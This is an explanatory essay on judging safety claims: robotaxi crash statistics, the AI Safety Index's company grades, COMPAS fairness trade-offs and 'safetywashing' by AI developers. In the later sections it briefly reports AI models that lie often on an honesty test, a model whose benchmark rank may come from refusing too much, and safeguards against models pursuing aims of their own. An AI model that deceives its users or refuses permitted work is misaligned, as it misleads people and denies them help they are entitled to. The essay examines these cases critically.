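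In Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*, David Zipper of MIT objects that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Waymo partly addresses this by adjusting for location, but it doesn't adjust for time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering insurance claims over 25 million miles, found that Waymo's advantage in injury claims fell only slightly, from 92% to 90%, when the comparison was limited to recent car models. No similar comparison exists for sober, attentive drivers or for taxi drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

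Waymo's evidence supports the claim that, on city streets in places without much snow, its cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than the people who drive there now. It doesn't yet support the same claim about freeways or about deaths.

### Why deaths take so many miles

Many people think of deaths when they ask whether a car is safe, but deaths are so rare that even a long record without one can be very weak evidence of safety.

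Call the true rate λ deaths per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which for a very small λ is almost exactly e^(−λn). The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would have produced such a record only 5% of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

The rule in the hospital's safety case comes from this. In the United States, traffic has killed a little over one person per 100 million miles in recent years. The upper bound falls to one per 100 million only when *n* reaches 300 million miles without a death. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be too few even if no one had died.

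In practice the company would probably need more than 300 million miles. A car exactly twice as safe as human drivers would still kill 1.5 people on average over that distance, and its chance of killing no one is e^(−1.5), or 22%. After one death the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, so the company would need 474 million miles. After two it becomes 6.30, and the company would need 630 million.

Waymo says it has driven too few miles to judge deaths separately, and groups them with serious injuries. The combined category has enough data for a comparison. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%, which implies about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. It also simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.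 These simulation results are encouraging, but they don't measure deaths on the road, and reconstructions of human drivers' crashes can't include any new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

The same formula applies to Tesla's driverless cars. In July 2026, the company announced that they had driven 380,000 miles without a "notable incident" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the rate Tesla assumes for human drivers, people driving that distance would be expected to have about 1.1 injury crashes, and would have a one in three chance of having none. Crash statistics also have no "notable incident" category, so there was no human figure to compare with Tesla's.

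By October the fleet had driven eight times as far, and Tesla named the events it was counting:

| Event, none in 3.1 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Chance that they would also have had none |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with an injury | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | about 0.5 | about 60% |

This is strong evidence about injuries, if Tesla's estimate for human drivers is right, and decent evidence about airbags. It is almost no evidence about pedestrians and cyclists, because human drivers would most likely have had a clean record too. "Zero injuries" also doesn't mean zero crashes. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* counts 43 reports on Tesla robotaxis in the federal file, mostly of crashes at walking pace or slower, and notes that Tesla's total excludes miles driven with a safety monitor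 on board.

### Signs of a mismatch

An evaluator can often spot a number that doesn't fit its claim without repeating the measurement:

- The claim says "safe" or "safer", and only a footnote says what the company counted.
- The two halves of a ratio cover different events, roads, vehicles or years.
- A mindless strategy, such as refusing everything or always answering "unsafe", would score well.
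- The score rises with something that the claim isn't about, such as general ability or the share of highway driving.
- Another test of the same thing ranks the products differently, and nobody has explained why.
- A person or a model graded the results for "safety" without a written definition.
- The record shows zero events, but the baseline predicts fewer than three.
- The evidence is about a person and a machine together, and the claim is about the machine.

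## Comparing claims made in different senses

Two safety claims can be hard to compare even when the evidence fits each one. Suppose one company shows that its chatbot rarely gives harmful answers, and another shows that it has a serious plan for controlling future systems. A journalist who asks which company is safer has good evidence about both, but the evidence concerns different things.

An evaluator can try four approaches, starting with the one that needs the fewest assumptions:

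1. Check whether one company is at least as good as the other in every sense.
2. Convert all the harms to a common scale, such as expected deaths.
3. Combine the separate scores with stated weights, and see whether the ranking survives a change of weights.
4. Report a separate verdict for each sense and give no ranking.

### Nine companies in six domains

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a useful test of these approaches because it ranks companies on several senses of safety at once. The institute is an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all from AI. For the summer edition, it collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, which it sorted into six domains:

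- Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside checks on those tests.
- Current harms covers benchmark scores, privacy, watermarks, military use and incidents that hurt people.
- Safety frameworks are a company's published rules for identifying and handling severe risks.
- Existential safety covers plans and research for keeping control of far more capable systems.
- Governance covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
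- Information sharing covers what a company discloses and how it engages with regulation.

Seven outside reviewers gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged their grades to get a score for each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get the total.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Total |
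|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
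| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

### At least as good in every sense

One option dominates another if it is at least as good by every criterion and better by at least one. The dominant option has the higher weighted total whatever weights an evaluator chooses, as long as some weight falls on a criterion where it is better. If X dominates Y, and they score *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* on criterion *i*, which has weight *wᵢ* ≥ 0, then X's lead is Σ *wᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*), and none of the terms is negative. The evaluator doesn't need to know how much better a grade of B is than a grade of C.

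No company has a higher letter grade than Anthropic in any column, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind match its C+ for risk assessment and OpenAI matches its D+ for existential safety.

Nine companies make 36 pairs, and one company dominates the other by letter grade in 31 of them. The exceptions are Meta paired with Z.ai or Alibaba, and xAI paired with Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. In each of these five pairs, the company with the better grade for current harms has worse grades for both risk assessment and safety frameworks. These pairs are therefore hard to rank because one company has a better record with its products and the other does more testing and rule-writing.

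Rounding makes Anthropic's position look slightly stronger than it is. The Future of Life Institute gives both Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ on risk assessment, but it puts OpenAI ahead, and reviewers praised OpenAI's broad range of tests. The institute gives OpenAI's total of 2.28 a C because it rounds down and a C+ starts at 2.3. If it rounds domain scores the same way, a C+ covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7, so OpenAI's lead on risk assessment is less than 0.4.

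Multiplying the totals by six gives the sum of each company's domain scores, 15.96 for Anthropic and 13.68 for OpenAI. If OpenAI leads by 0.4 on risk assessment, Anthropic must lead by 2.28 + 0.4 = 2.68 over the other five domains together, or 0.536 per domain. Give risk assessment the weight *w* and share the rest equally. OpenAI comes first only if

0.4*w* > 0.536(1 − *w*), so *w* > 0.57

For OpenAI to overtake Anthropic, risk assessment would need at least 57% of the weight, and more if OpenAI's lead in that category is smaller than assumed. Anthropic therefore stays first under almost any weighting. The most likely exception is an evaluator who counts only risk assessment and existential safety, because the two companies have the same letter grade in both and Anthropic's lead in existential safety may be tiny.

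Lower in the ranking, rounding makes the letter grades and the totals disagree. Alibaba's letter grades match Z.ai's in five domains and are better on governance, yet Z.ai's total is higher by 0.01. A gap of that size means very little. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised Alibaba from D- to D+, its total would rise by 0.6 ÷ 7 ÷ 6, or about 0.014.

Dominance also becomes rarer as an evaluator splits the criteria more finely. The evidence for current harms includes HELM Safety, a set of five tests run by Stanford researchers. Alibaba's model scored 0.98 on it, OpenAI's 0.97 and Anthropic's 0.96. If HELM Safety counts as a criterion of its own, Anthropic no longer dominates either company. A difference of 0.02 is too small to justify giving up a clear ranking, so an evaluator should decide beforehand how big a difference has to be to matter.

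### Putting the harms on one scale

When neither option dominates, an evaluator can try to express every harm in the same unit and add up the expected losses.

Suppose a health service is comparing two chatbots. Bad advice leads to two deaths a year with chatbot A and ten with chatbot B. But the model inside A is more capable, and each year it is available adds a probability *p* of a catastrophe that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths a year is 2 + 1,000,000*p* for A and 10 for B, so A is safer only if *p* is below 8 in a million. Nobody can estimate *p* that accurately, so the ranking would depend on a guess even if the health service counted the deaths from bad advice perfectly.

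Like any calculation of expected loss, this one requires a common scale for deaths and harms such as unfairly refused loans. It doesn't account for whether people consented to the risk, or for many people's particular dread of large disasters.

If one of the harms is enormous, it can outweigh all the others. The Future of Life Institute records that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI at roughly 25%. If only a hundredth of that probability were for human extinction, the expected loss in a population of eight billion would be 20 million lives, and no plausible difference in the chatbots' medical advice could change their ranking. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at zero would rank the same chatbots on medical advice alone.

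A common scale works better when the harms are frequent and similar in kind. A road safety agency can defend treating a certain number of broken legs as equal to one death because it can count both, and it can show how the ranking of two cars would change if that number were wrong.

### Weighting the senses

Weighting is a less ambitious method, in which the evaluator grades each sense of "safety" by its own standards, then states how much each grade counts. The important test is whether the ranking stays the same under other reasonable weights.

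Meta has a higher total score than Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu (1.32 against 0.88), but a lower grade for current harms (D- against C-). The institute's scale gives 2.0 points for a C, 1.0 for a D and 0 for an F, then adds 0.3 for a plus and subtracts 0.3 for a minus.

| Domain | Meta | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.3 | 0 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Existential safety | 0 | 0 |
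| Governance | 1.3 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| *Average of these five* | *1.12* | *0.34* |
| Current harms | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Let current harms have the weight *w*, and let the other five domains share the rest equally:

Meta = 0.7*w* + 1.12(1 − *w*)

Z.ai = 1.7*w* + 0.34(1 − *w*)

The scores are equal when 1.0*w* = 0.78(1 − *w*), which gives *w* = 0.78 ÷ 1.78, or about 44%. Meta is ahead below that weight, and Z.ai is ahead above it. The institute weights the six domains equally, so current harms count for about 17%.

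The letters don't reproduce the published totals, because the institute averaged the scores before rounding them. With equal weights, the letters give Meta 1.05 instead of 1.32, and Z.ai 0.57 instead of 0.88. The 44% is therefore only approximate, but the published totals help to narrow it down. A D- covers scores from 0.7 to 1.0 and a C- from 1.7 to 2.0, so Z.ai's lead on current harms, *d*, is somewhere between 0.7 and 1.3. The totals put Meta 6 × 0.44 = 2.64 points ahead over all six domains, so it leads by (2.64 + *d*) ÷ 5 in the average of the other five. The two companies are then level when

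*w* = (2.64 + *d*) ÷ (2.64 + 6*d*)

This gives 49% if *d* is 0.7 and 38% if *d* is 1.3. Meta should rank first for anyone who gives current harms less than 38% of the weight, and Z.ai for anyone who gives them more than 49%. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager might give current harms nearly all the weight, while an official preparing for much more powerful models might give them a tenth.

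The evaluator should also check the evidence for the grades before relying on them. For Meta's current harms, one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety and incidents with sexualised companion chatbots. Meta's latest model had no results on any of the four public sets of safety tests the institute used, whereas Z.ai's had results on all four. The two companies' grades are therefore based partly on different evidence. A company with more users also has more chances to hurt somebody, but the institute lists incidents without dividing them by the amount of use, whereas crash statistics divide crashes by miles driven.

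Averaging lets a good grade make up for a bad one. For example, Anthropic's B+ for information sharing partly offsets its D+ for existential safety. Someone who objects to this could instead require a minimum grade in every domain. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would meet a minimum of D, and no company would meet a minimum of C.

### Separate verdicts

If reasonable people's weights would produce different rankings, the evaluator should publish the verdicts separately. For Meta and Z.ai, the verdicts would be that Meta has better grades for testing, rules and governance, Z.ai has a better grade for current harms, and neither has a credible plan for controlling much more capable systems. The evaluator can also give the weight at which the ranking changes, so that readers can compare it with their own.

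Declining to rank two companies is different from calling them equally safe. If they were equally safe, any small improvement by Meta would put it ahead. But if Meta published a slightly better whistleblowing policy, the parent and the official would still disagree about which company is safer, and neither would have a reason to change their answer.

A buyer with one contract to award still has to choose, but usually has a particular use in mind. The buyer can weight the different senses of safety for that use, even if those weights would make no sense for the public as a whole. A school, for example, has good reason to give children's safety most of the weight and to ignore how the supplier lobbies.

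### Who chose the criteria

An evaluator who tries many weights still accepts the institute's list of things to weigh. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing AI vastly more capable than humans until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company has endorsed this statement and whether it answered the institute's own survey. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement, and a few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did too, but none of those three companies' leaders did.

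These two indicators can't have changed the ranking much. If a reviewer counted all ten equally, the two together would make up a thirtieth of the total, or at most 0.14 points. That is enough to reorder Z.ai and Alibaba but not Z.ai and Meta. The indicators do show, however, that under the index's concept of safety, a company that believes it can build such a system safely loses credit for acting on that belief.

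The division into domains has a larger effect. Five of the six concern how companies test, plan, govern themselves and communicate, and only one concerns the harm products do now. Bias appears only in some of the benchmarks. The institute already sorts its current-harms indicators into four groups: benchmark performance, digital responsibility, incidents and military use. If it had made each group a separate domain, current harms would have counted for four-ninths (44%) of the total. At about that weight, Z.ai's overall score would equal Meta's if the average grades for current harms stayed the same.

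Within each domain, the reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. An outsider therefore can't tell how much of an F comes from a missing document and how much from a bad test result. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. The institute does publish the evidence it gave the reviewers, so a reader who distrusts the grades can assign new ones.

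The reviewers and indicators can also change between editions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, ranked Meta and Z.ai in the opposite order, with Z.ai ahead by 1.12 to 1.10. By the next edition, the institute had added a new reviewer and two indicators, both under current harms. Meta's rise may well reflect better conduct, since it had published a more detailed safety framework, but the two editions can't show how much of the rise is due to conduct because their indicators and reviewers differ.

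Mistral, whose models are open-weight, argues in AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* that the institute designed the index's criteria for closed models. Mistral has a point about one indicator, which measures whether a developer can stop people from removing safeguards by retraining a model. Developers that publish their best models do badly on it. The institute also lists concentration of power among the harms it doesn't measure, so Mistral can't get credit for the main benefit it claims for open models.

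But openness doesn't explain most of Mistral's score. AFP notes that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also publish many open-weight models, and all three placed higher. Another indicator, on privacy, favours open weights because it includes whether users can run a company's best model on their own machines. Mistral's model also came last in all four sets of safety tests. The company has not published a safety framework, which it could do without closing its models.

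### Rankings of models

Ranking models by their answers to test questions can produce quite a different order. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers the results of several such tests, including HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break regulations or company policies. A dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, combines tests of lying, overconfidence, weapons knowledge and resistance to misuse. Lower scores are better.

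| Company | Index total | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 |

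Alibaba comes first on HELM Safety but sixth in the index, two places below Meta, which has no test scores. Z.ai comes first on AIR-Bench. xAI comes third on the dashboard but has an F for current harms, because the reviewers gave weight to reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors. DeepSeek V3.2 gets a B in a preliminary list of models in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, the same grade as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the institute gives DeepSeek as a company an F.

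These results don't contradict one another, because the index mostly assesses what companies do, while the tests measure how models respond. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly concludes that, for buyers, the index is more useful for judging a supplier's governance than for ranking its products.

The test scores need the same scrutiny as the grades. Z.ai's model ranked first on AIR-Bench, refusing 94% of its requests, but scored lowest of all, 0.46, on the part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model stays helpful as well as harmless. Its AIR-Bench rank may therefore be partly due to refusing too much. Google's model scored 0.00 on BBQ, HELM Safety's bias test, but its published average of 0.87 covers only the other four parts. Including BBQ would lower the average to 0.70, just above Mistral's, which does include a poor BBQ result. Leaving out the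 zero may be reasonable, since it is so far below what guessing would produce that the model probably answered in the wrong format, but the ranking depends on that decision.

### Criteria that cannot all hold

A company could in principle earn an A in all six of the institute's domains, but some pairs of criteria are mathematically impossible to satisfy together. The best-known example comes from a dispute over whether COMPAS is "fair". Some American courts use this score to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, denied this.

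*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains how analyses of COMPAS reached opposite conclusions. ProPublica measured the share of defendants rated high-risk among those who did not go on to reoffend. This false positive rate was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants low-risk about half as often as white defendants, so both kinds of error disadvantaged black defendants.

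Northpointe measured what share of the people COMPAS rated high-risk went on to reoffend. This share, called the positive predictive value, was about the same for Black and white defendants, so a judge could take a high score equally seriously whatever the defendant's race.

Chouldechova checked both claims on ProPublica's data, which covered 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Both were correct. Some critics had argued that ProPublica set the threshold for "high-risk" too low, at scores above 4 out of 10, but the error rates were also unequal with the threshold at 7.

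The explanation lies in the base rate, the share of each group that reoffends. In these data, it was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Let *p* be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, FPR the false positive rate, and FNR the false negative rate, which is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. In a group of *N* people, the score correctly flags *p*(1 − FNR)*N* reoffenders. If those make up a share PPV of everyone flagged, the number of people wrongly flagged must be (1 − PPV)/PPV times as large. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives Chouldechova's formula:

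FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different *p*, their FPRs must also differ. The example below uses the real base rates and two invented figures: in each group, the score flags 70% of reoffenders, and 65% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
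| Reoffend and flagged (70%) | 357 | 273 |
| All flagged | 549 | 420 |
| Flagged but don't reoffend | 192 | 147 |
| False positive rate | 192 / 490 = 39% | 147 / 610 = 24% |

Even though the score is equal for both groups by two measures, a black defendant who does not reoffend is 1.6 times as likely to get a high-risk label. The real gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders, which makes the last factor in the formula larger for black defendants.

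Equalizing the error rates makes the predictive value of a high score differ by race. If the score wrongly flags 30% of non-reoffenders and misses 30% of reoffenders in both groups, 71% of flagged black defendants reoffend but only 60% of flagged white defendants do. If predictive value and the false positive rate are kept equal instead, the miss rates differ. In this example, the score would catch 70% of white reoffenders but only 43% of black ones. All three measures can be equal only if the groups have equal base rates or the score never wrongly flags anybody.

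### What the formula left to decide

Once both sides accept the figures, they still have to decide which kind of equality matters for a given use. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and shows that the effect of unequal errors depends on what a court does with the score. Suppose a high-risk label means 12 months in jail and a low-risk label means 2. With the invented figures above, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants serve 10 × (0.39 − 0.24) = 1.5 months longer on average than white defendants. But if a high score leads to help with housing or addiction instead of a longer sentence, wrongly flagged people benefit, and the same gap in false positives is a much weaker objection.

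The courts also have to decide how bad each error is. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. If the ratio is *c*, flagging a person minimises the expected harm when the chance of reoffending is above 1/(1 + *c*). The threshold is 28% when *c* is 2.6, and 6% when *c* is 15. A defendant with a 15% chance of reoffending would be low-risk by the first estimate and high-risk by the second. The common-scale problem therefore arises even when researchers compare only two harms.

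The dispute also involved a factual question that the formula can't answer, whether the base rates are right. Courts record the offences that police discover. If police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, the recorded difference between the groups will be larger than the true one. Better data could change that part of the dispute.

### How far this carries over to safety

The formula applies to some safety claims because a chatbot's filter is also a classifier. Suppose that 2% of requests in one language are attempts at crime and 1% in another. The filter catches 90% of these attempts in both languages, and half of the requests it blocks in each language are criminal. By the formula, it then blocks 1.8% of innocent requests in the first language and 0.9% in the second. The developer can say that a block is equally reliable in both languages, and users of the first language can say that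 the filter wrongly blocks them twice as often. Both claims about whether the filter is safe for its users are accurate. The rates could all be equal only if the filter were perfectly accurate or the share of criminal requests were the same in both languages.

For most senses of safety, nobody has proved that one conflicts with another, so an evaluator shouldn't accept a company's word that two of them do. A model can resist dangerous requests without becoming less helpful with harmless ones. Alibaba's model, for example, scored 0.99 on the part of HELM Safety that tests resistance to attempts to get round its safeguards, and 0.97 on the part that penalises needless refusals. Z.ai's low score on the second part therefore reflects how it built its model.

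The institute's indicators come closer to a real conflict over open weights. Companies score better on one indicator if they keep their best model's weights private, so that nobody can remove the safeguards. Another is based partly on whether users can download the weights and run the model privately, which would suit a hospital with confidential records. At present, no company can fully satisfy both. Unlike the conflict over COMPAS, this one depends on current technology. If developers learned to build safeguards that survive retraining, a company could publish its weights and still protect against misuse.

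## How companies use the word

Companies choose when to call something safe, which sense of the word to suggest, and what to say after a bad result. People who think a company is abusing that freedom accuse it of "safetywashing". The term appeared around 2022 on forums for people worried about AI risk, who modelled it on "greenwashing". The standard example of greenwashing is a hotel that asks guests to reuse towels to help the environment, which also saves the hotel money on laundry.

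In its original sense, safetywashing means misleading people into thinking a product is safe, or that safety is a high priority for the company selling it. A company might set up a safety team with no power and show it to journalists, or talk about safety when it only means that its chatbot is polite. Ren and colleagues later applied the word to benchmark scores that mostly track capability.

The charge is that the audience comes away with a false belief and that the company is to blame for it. Blame is much harder to prove. An evaluator can often show that a statement misleads without knowing what anyone intended.

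### Claiming broadly and defending narrowly

In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named a way of arguing after the motte-and-bailey castle, which had a pleasant courtyard that was hard to defend (the bailey) and a cramped tower on a mound (the motte). The speaker makes an attractive broad claim, retreats to a narrow one under attack, and returns to the broad one when the critics have gone. A supplier might advertise a "safe" chatbot, tell a critic that it only meant a 96% refusal rate on its own test, and leave the advertisement as it was. It is fine for the supplier to clarify its claim, but wrong to return to the broad one afterwards.

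In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) describe a related practice they call glosslighting, from "glossary" and "gaslight". A speaker uses a word that has been given a technical definition to evoke its familiar meaning, but can fall back on the technical definition if challenged. The speaker can do this with a single word, without making two different statements. One of their examples is "alignment". The public hears a promise that AI will be in harmony with human values, while developers usually mean that they trained the model towards a narrow substitute, such as a score based on which answers people preferred.

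"Safety" fits the definition, though it isn't among their examples. A parent who reads that a chatbot is safe may think it won't harm a child, when the developer means that it rarely broke the company's content rules in testing.

A speaker can glosslight without intending to deceive. LaCroix and colleagues compare glosslighting to political code words, which people can repeat without knowing what they signal. The misunderstanding only has to be foreseeable, and the speaker has to benefit from it or work in an institution that rewards it. This makes glosslighting easier to establish than lying, but it also makes the charge very broad. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from intolerable risk and know that the public takes the word to mean something stronger. If foreseeability alone were enough, every engineer who certifies a lathe as safe would be glosslighting.

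A fairer test is whether the speaker explains the narrow sense where the audience will see it, before anyone complains. LaCroix and colleagues would probably find this too lenient, because they think footnotes and scare quotes don't remove the responsibility for a misleading word, and they recommend plain descriptions instead. They argue from examples and don't measure how many people a term misleads, so anyone who suspects that a particular use of "safe" is misleading would still have to ask readers what they took it to mean.

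OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 shows how a company can defend a broad commitment on narrow grounds. Gallagher describes the case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's safety framework, that rating appeared to require safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI says it is activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it concedes that they may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

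OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics read the framework and found no ambiguity.

OpenAI could be right about what it meant, since people sometimes write rules badly. An evaluator can check whether OpenAI stated the extra condition before the model reached the High rating. An evaluator can also check whether the company then corrects the framework, because leaving the broad wording in place would let it claim the stronger commitment again.

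### Offering work in place of results

Companies often support a claim that a model is safe by describing how hard they worked on it. For example, OpenAI wrote that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it. This is evidence of the company's care, but the results need a separate check.

Google did something similar in February 2026, when it released a new version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. According to Gallagher, the update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations whenever an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that additional evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch.

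A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. Even if Gallagher is wrong, readers of Google's reply learned only that tests had taken place and that Google was satisfied, not what the tests measured or how the model scored.

An evaluator of such a claim should ask what test result would have stopped the release. If the company can name one and publish the actual result beside it, the tests are evidence about the claim. If no result would have stopped the release, the tests may still have been useful research, but passing them doesn't support the claim.

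### Replacing one sense with another

Sometimes a company keeps talking about safety while the danger it has in mind changes. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants much stricter regulation, collects apparent examples in *Artificial Guarantees*. It quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warning that AI going wrong could mean "lights out for all of us". It then quotes him predicting that artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people in every area, will "change the world much less than we think".

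The two quotations don't establish much, because ControlAI gives neither dates nor context and a forecast may change for good reasons. A change is suspicious when a company earns trust by promising protection from one danger and later relies on that trust to make claims about a milder one. An evaluator can look for such cases by putting dated statements side by side, turning each into a completed claim and checking which details have changed.

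In early 2026 there were reports that OpenAI had gone further and dropped the word. Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that "safely" had disappeared from the mission statement in the company's tax filings. Fortune (2026) reported that the word had been in every previous filing. American nonprofits must describe their mission in their tax filings each year, and the tax authority can use this description to judge whether they still qualify for their tax exemption.

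The filings confirm the removal but not the history. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In OpenAI's return for 2024, signed in November 2025, it was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the wording for every year since 2016:

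| Tax year | Words about safety in the mission statement |
|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | wants to help the world build "safe AI technology" |
| 2021 | will itself "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 and 2023 | the same aim, plus AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | none |

"Safely" was therefore in the statement for only two years. But the phrase "safe AI technology" had been there from the beginning, and its removal is arguably the bigger change. OpenAI removed the promise about financial return in the same edit, just as it was restructuring its business.

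OpenAI's 2024 form still mentions safety in the description of its activities, which refers to the importance of building AI that "safely benefits humanity" and lists a new safety committee and several pieces of safety research. The edit removed safety from the statement that the tax authority can use to hold the nonprofit to its purpose. But the edit is weak evidence about whether OpenAI does less safety work. To judge that, an evaluator would need to look at staff, budgets and test results.

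### Moving the threshold

A company can also change how much risk it accepts without changing its stated limit. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a safety framework with an unusually clear limit. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts as an agent than when it only chats.

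xAI's next case, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. On a test of 1,000 questions, the margin of error around that score would be about three percentage points either way, so a pass by one point wouldn't show that the true rate was below half. (Nor is it obvious why a model that lies 49% of the time should count as safe.)

The remedy is to keep old versions of the framework, so that anyone can check whether the August 2025 version contained an exemption for coding models. A company with a good reason for an exemption can also announce the exemption before it has a model that needs one.

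### The pledges to pause

The most important thresholds were those at which companies said they would stop. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", and the institute urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore the commitments they had given up.

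Anthropic has explained its change in the most detail. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required the company to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached certain levels of ability, such as being able to help make biological weapons. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that, if it failed to do this, the original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

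Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons:

- *The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous.* Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial gave unclear results too, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
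- *Governments did not follow.* Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, policy moved towards competitiveness and growth.
- *One company cannot meet the highest requirements.* Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need government help.

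In place of the old commitments, the company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a roadmap of goals that it calls nonbinding and promises to grade in public. It also publishes risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The reports must discuss any gap between the company's own safeguards and its recommendations for the industry.

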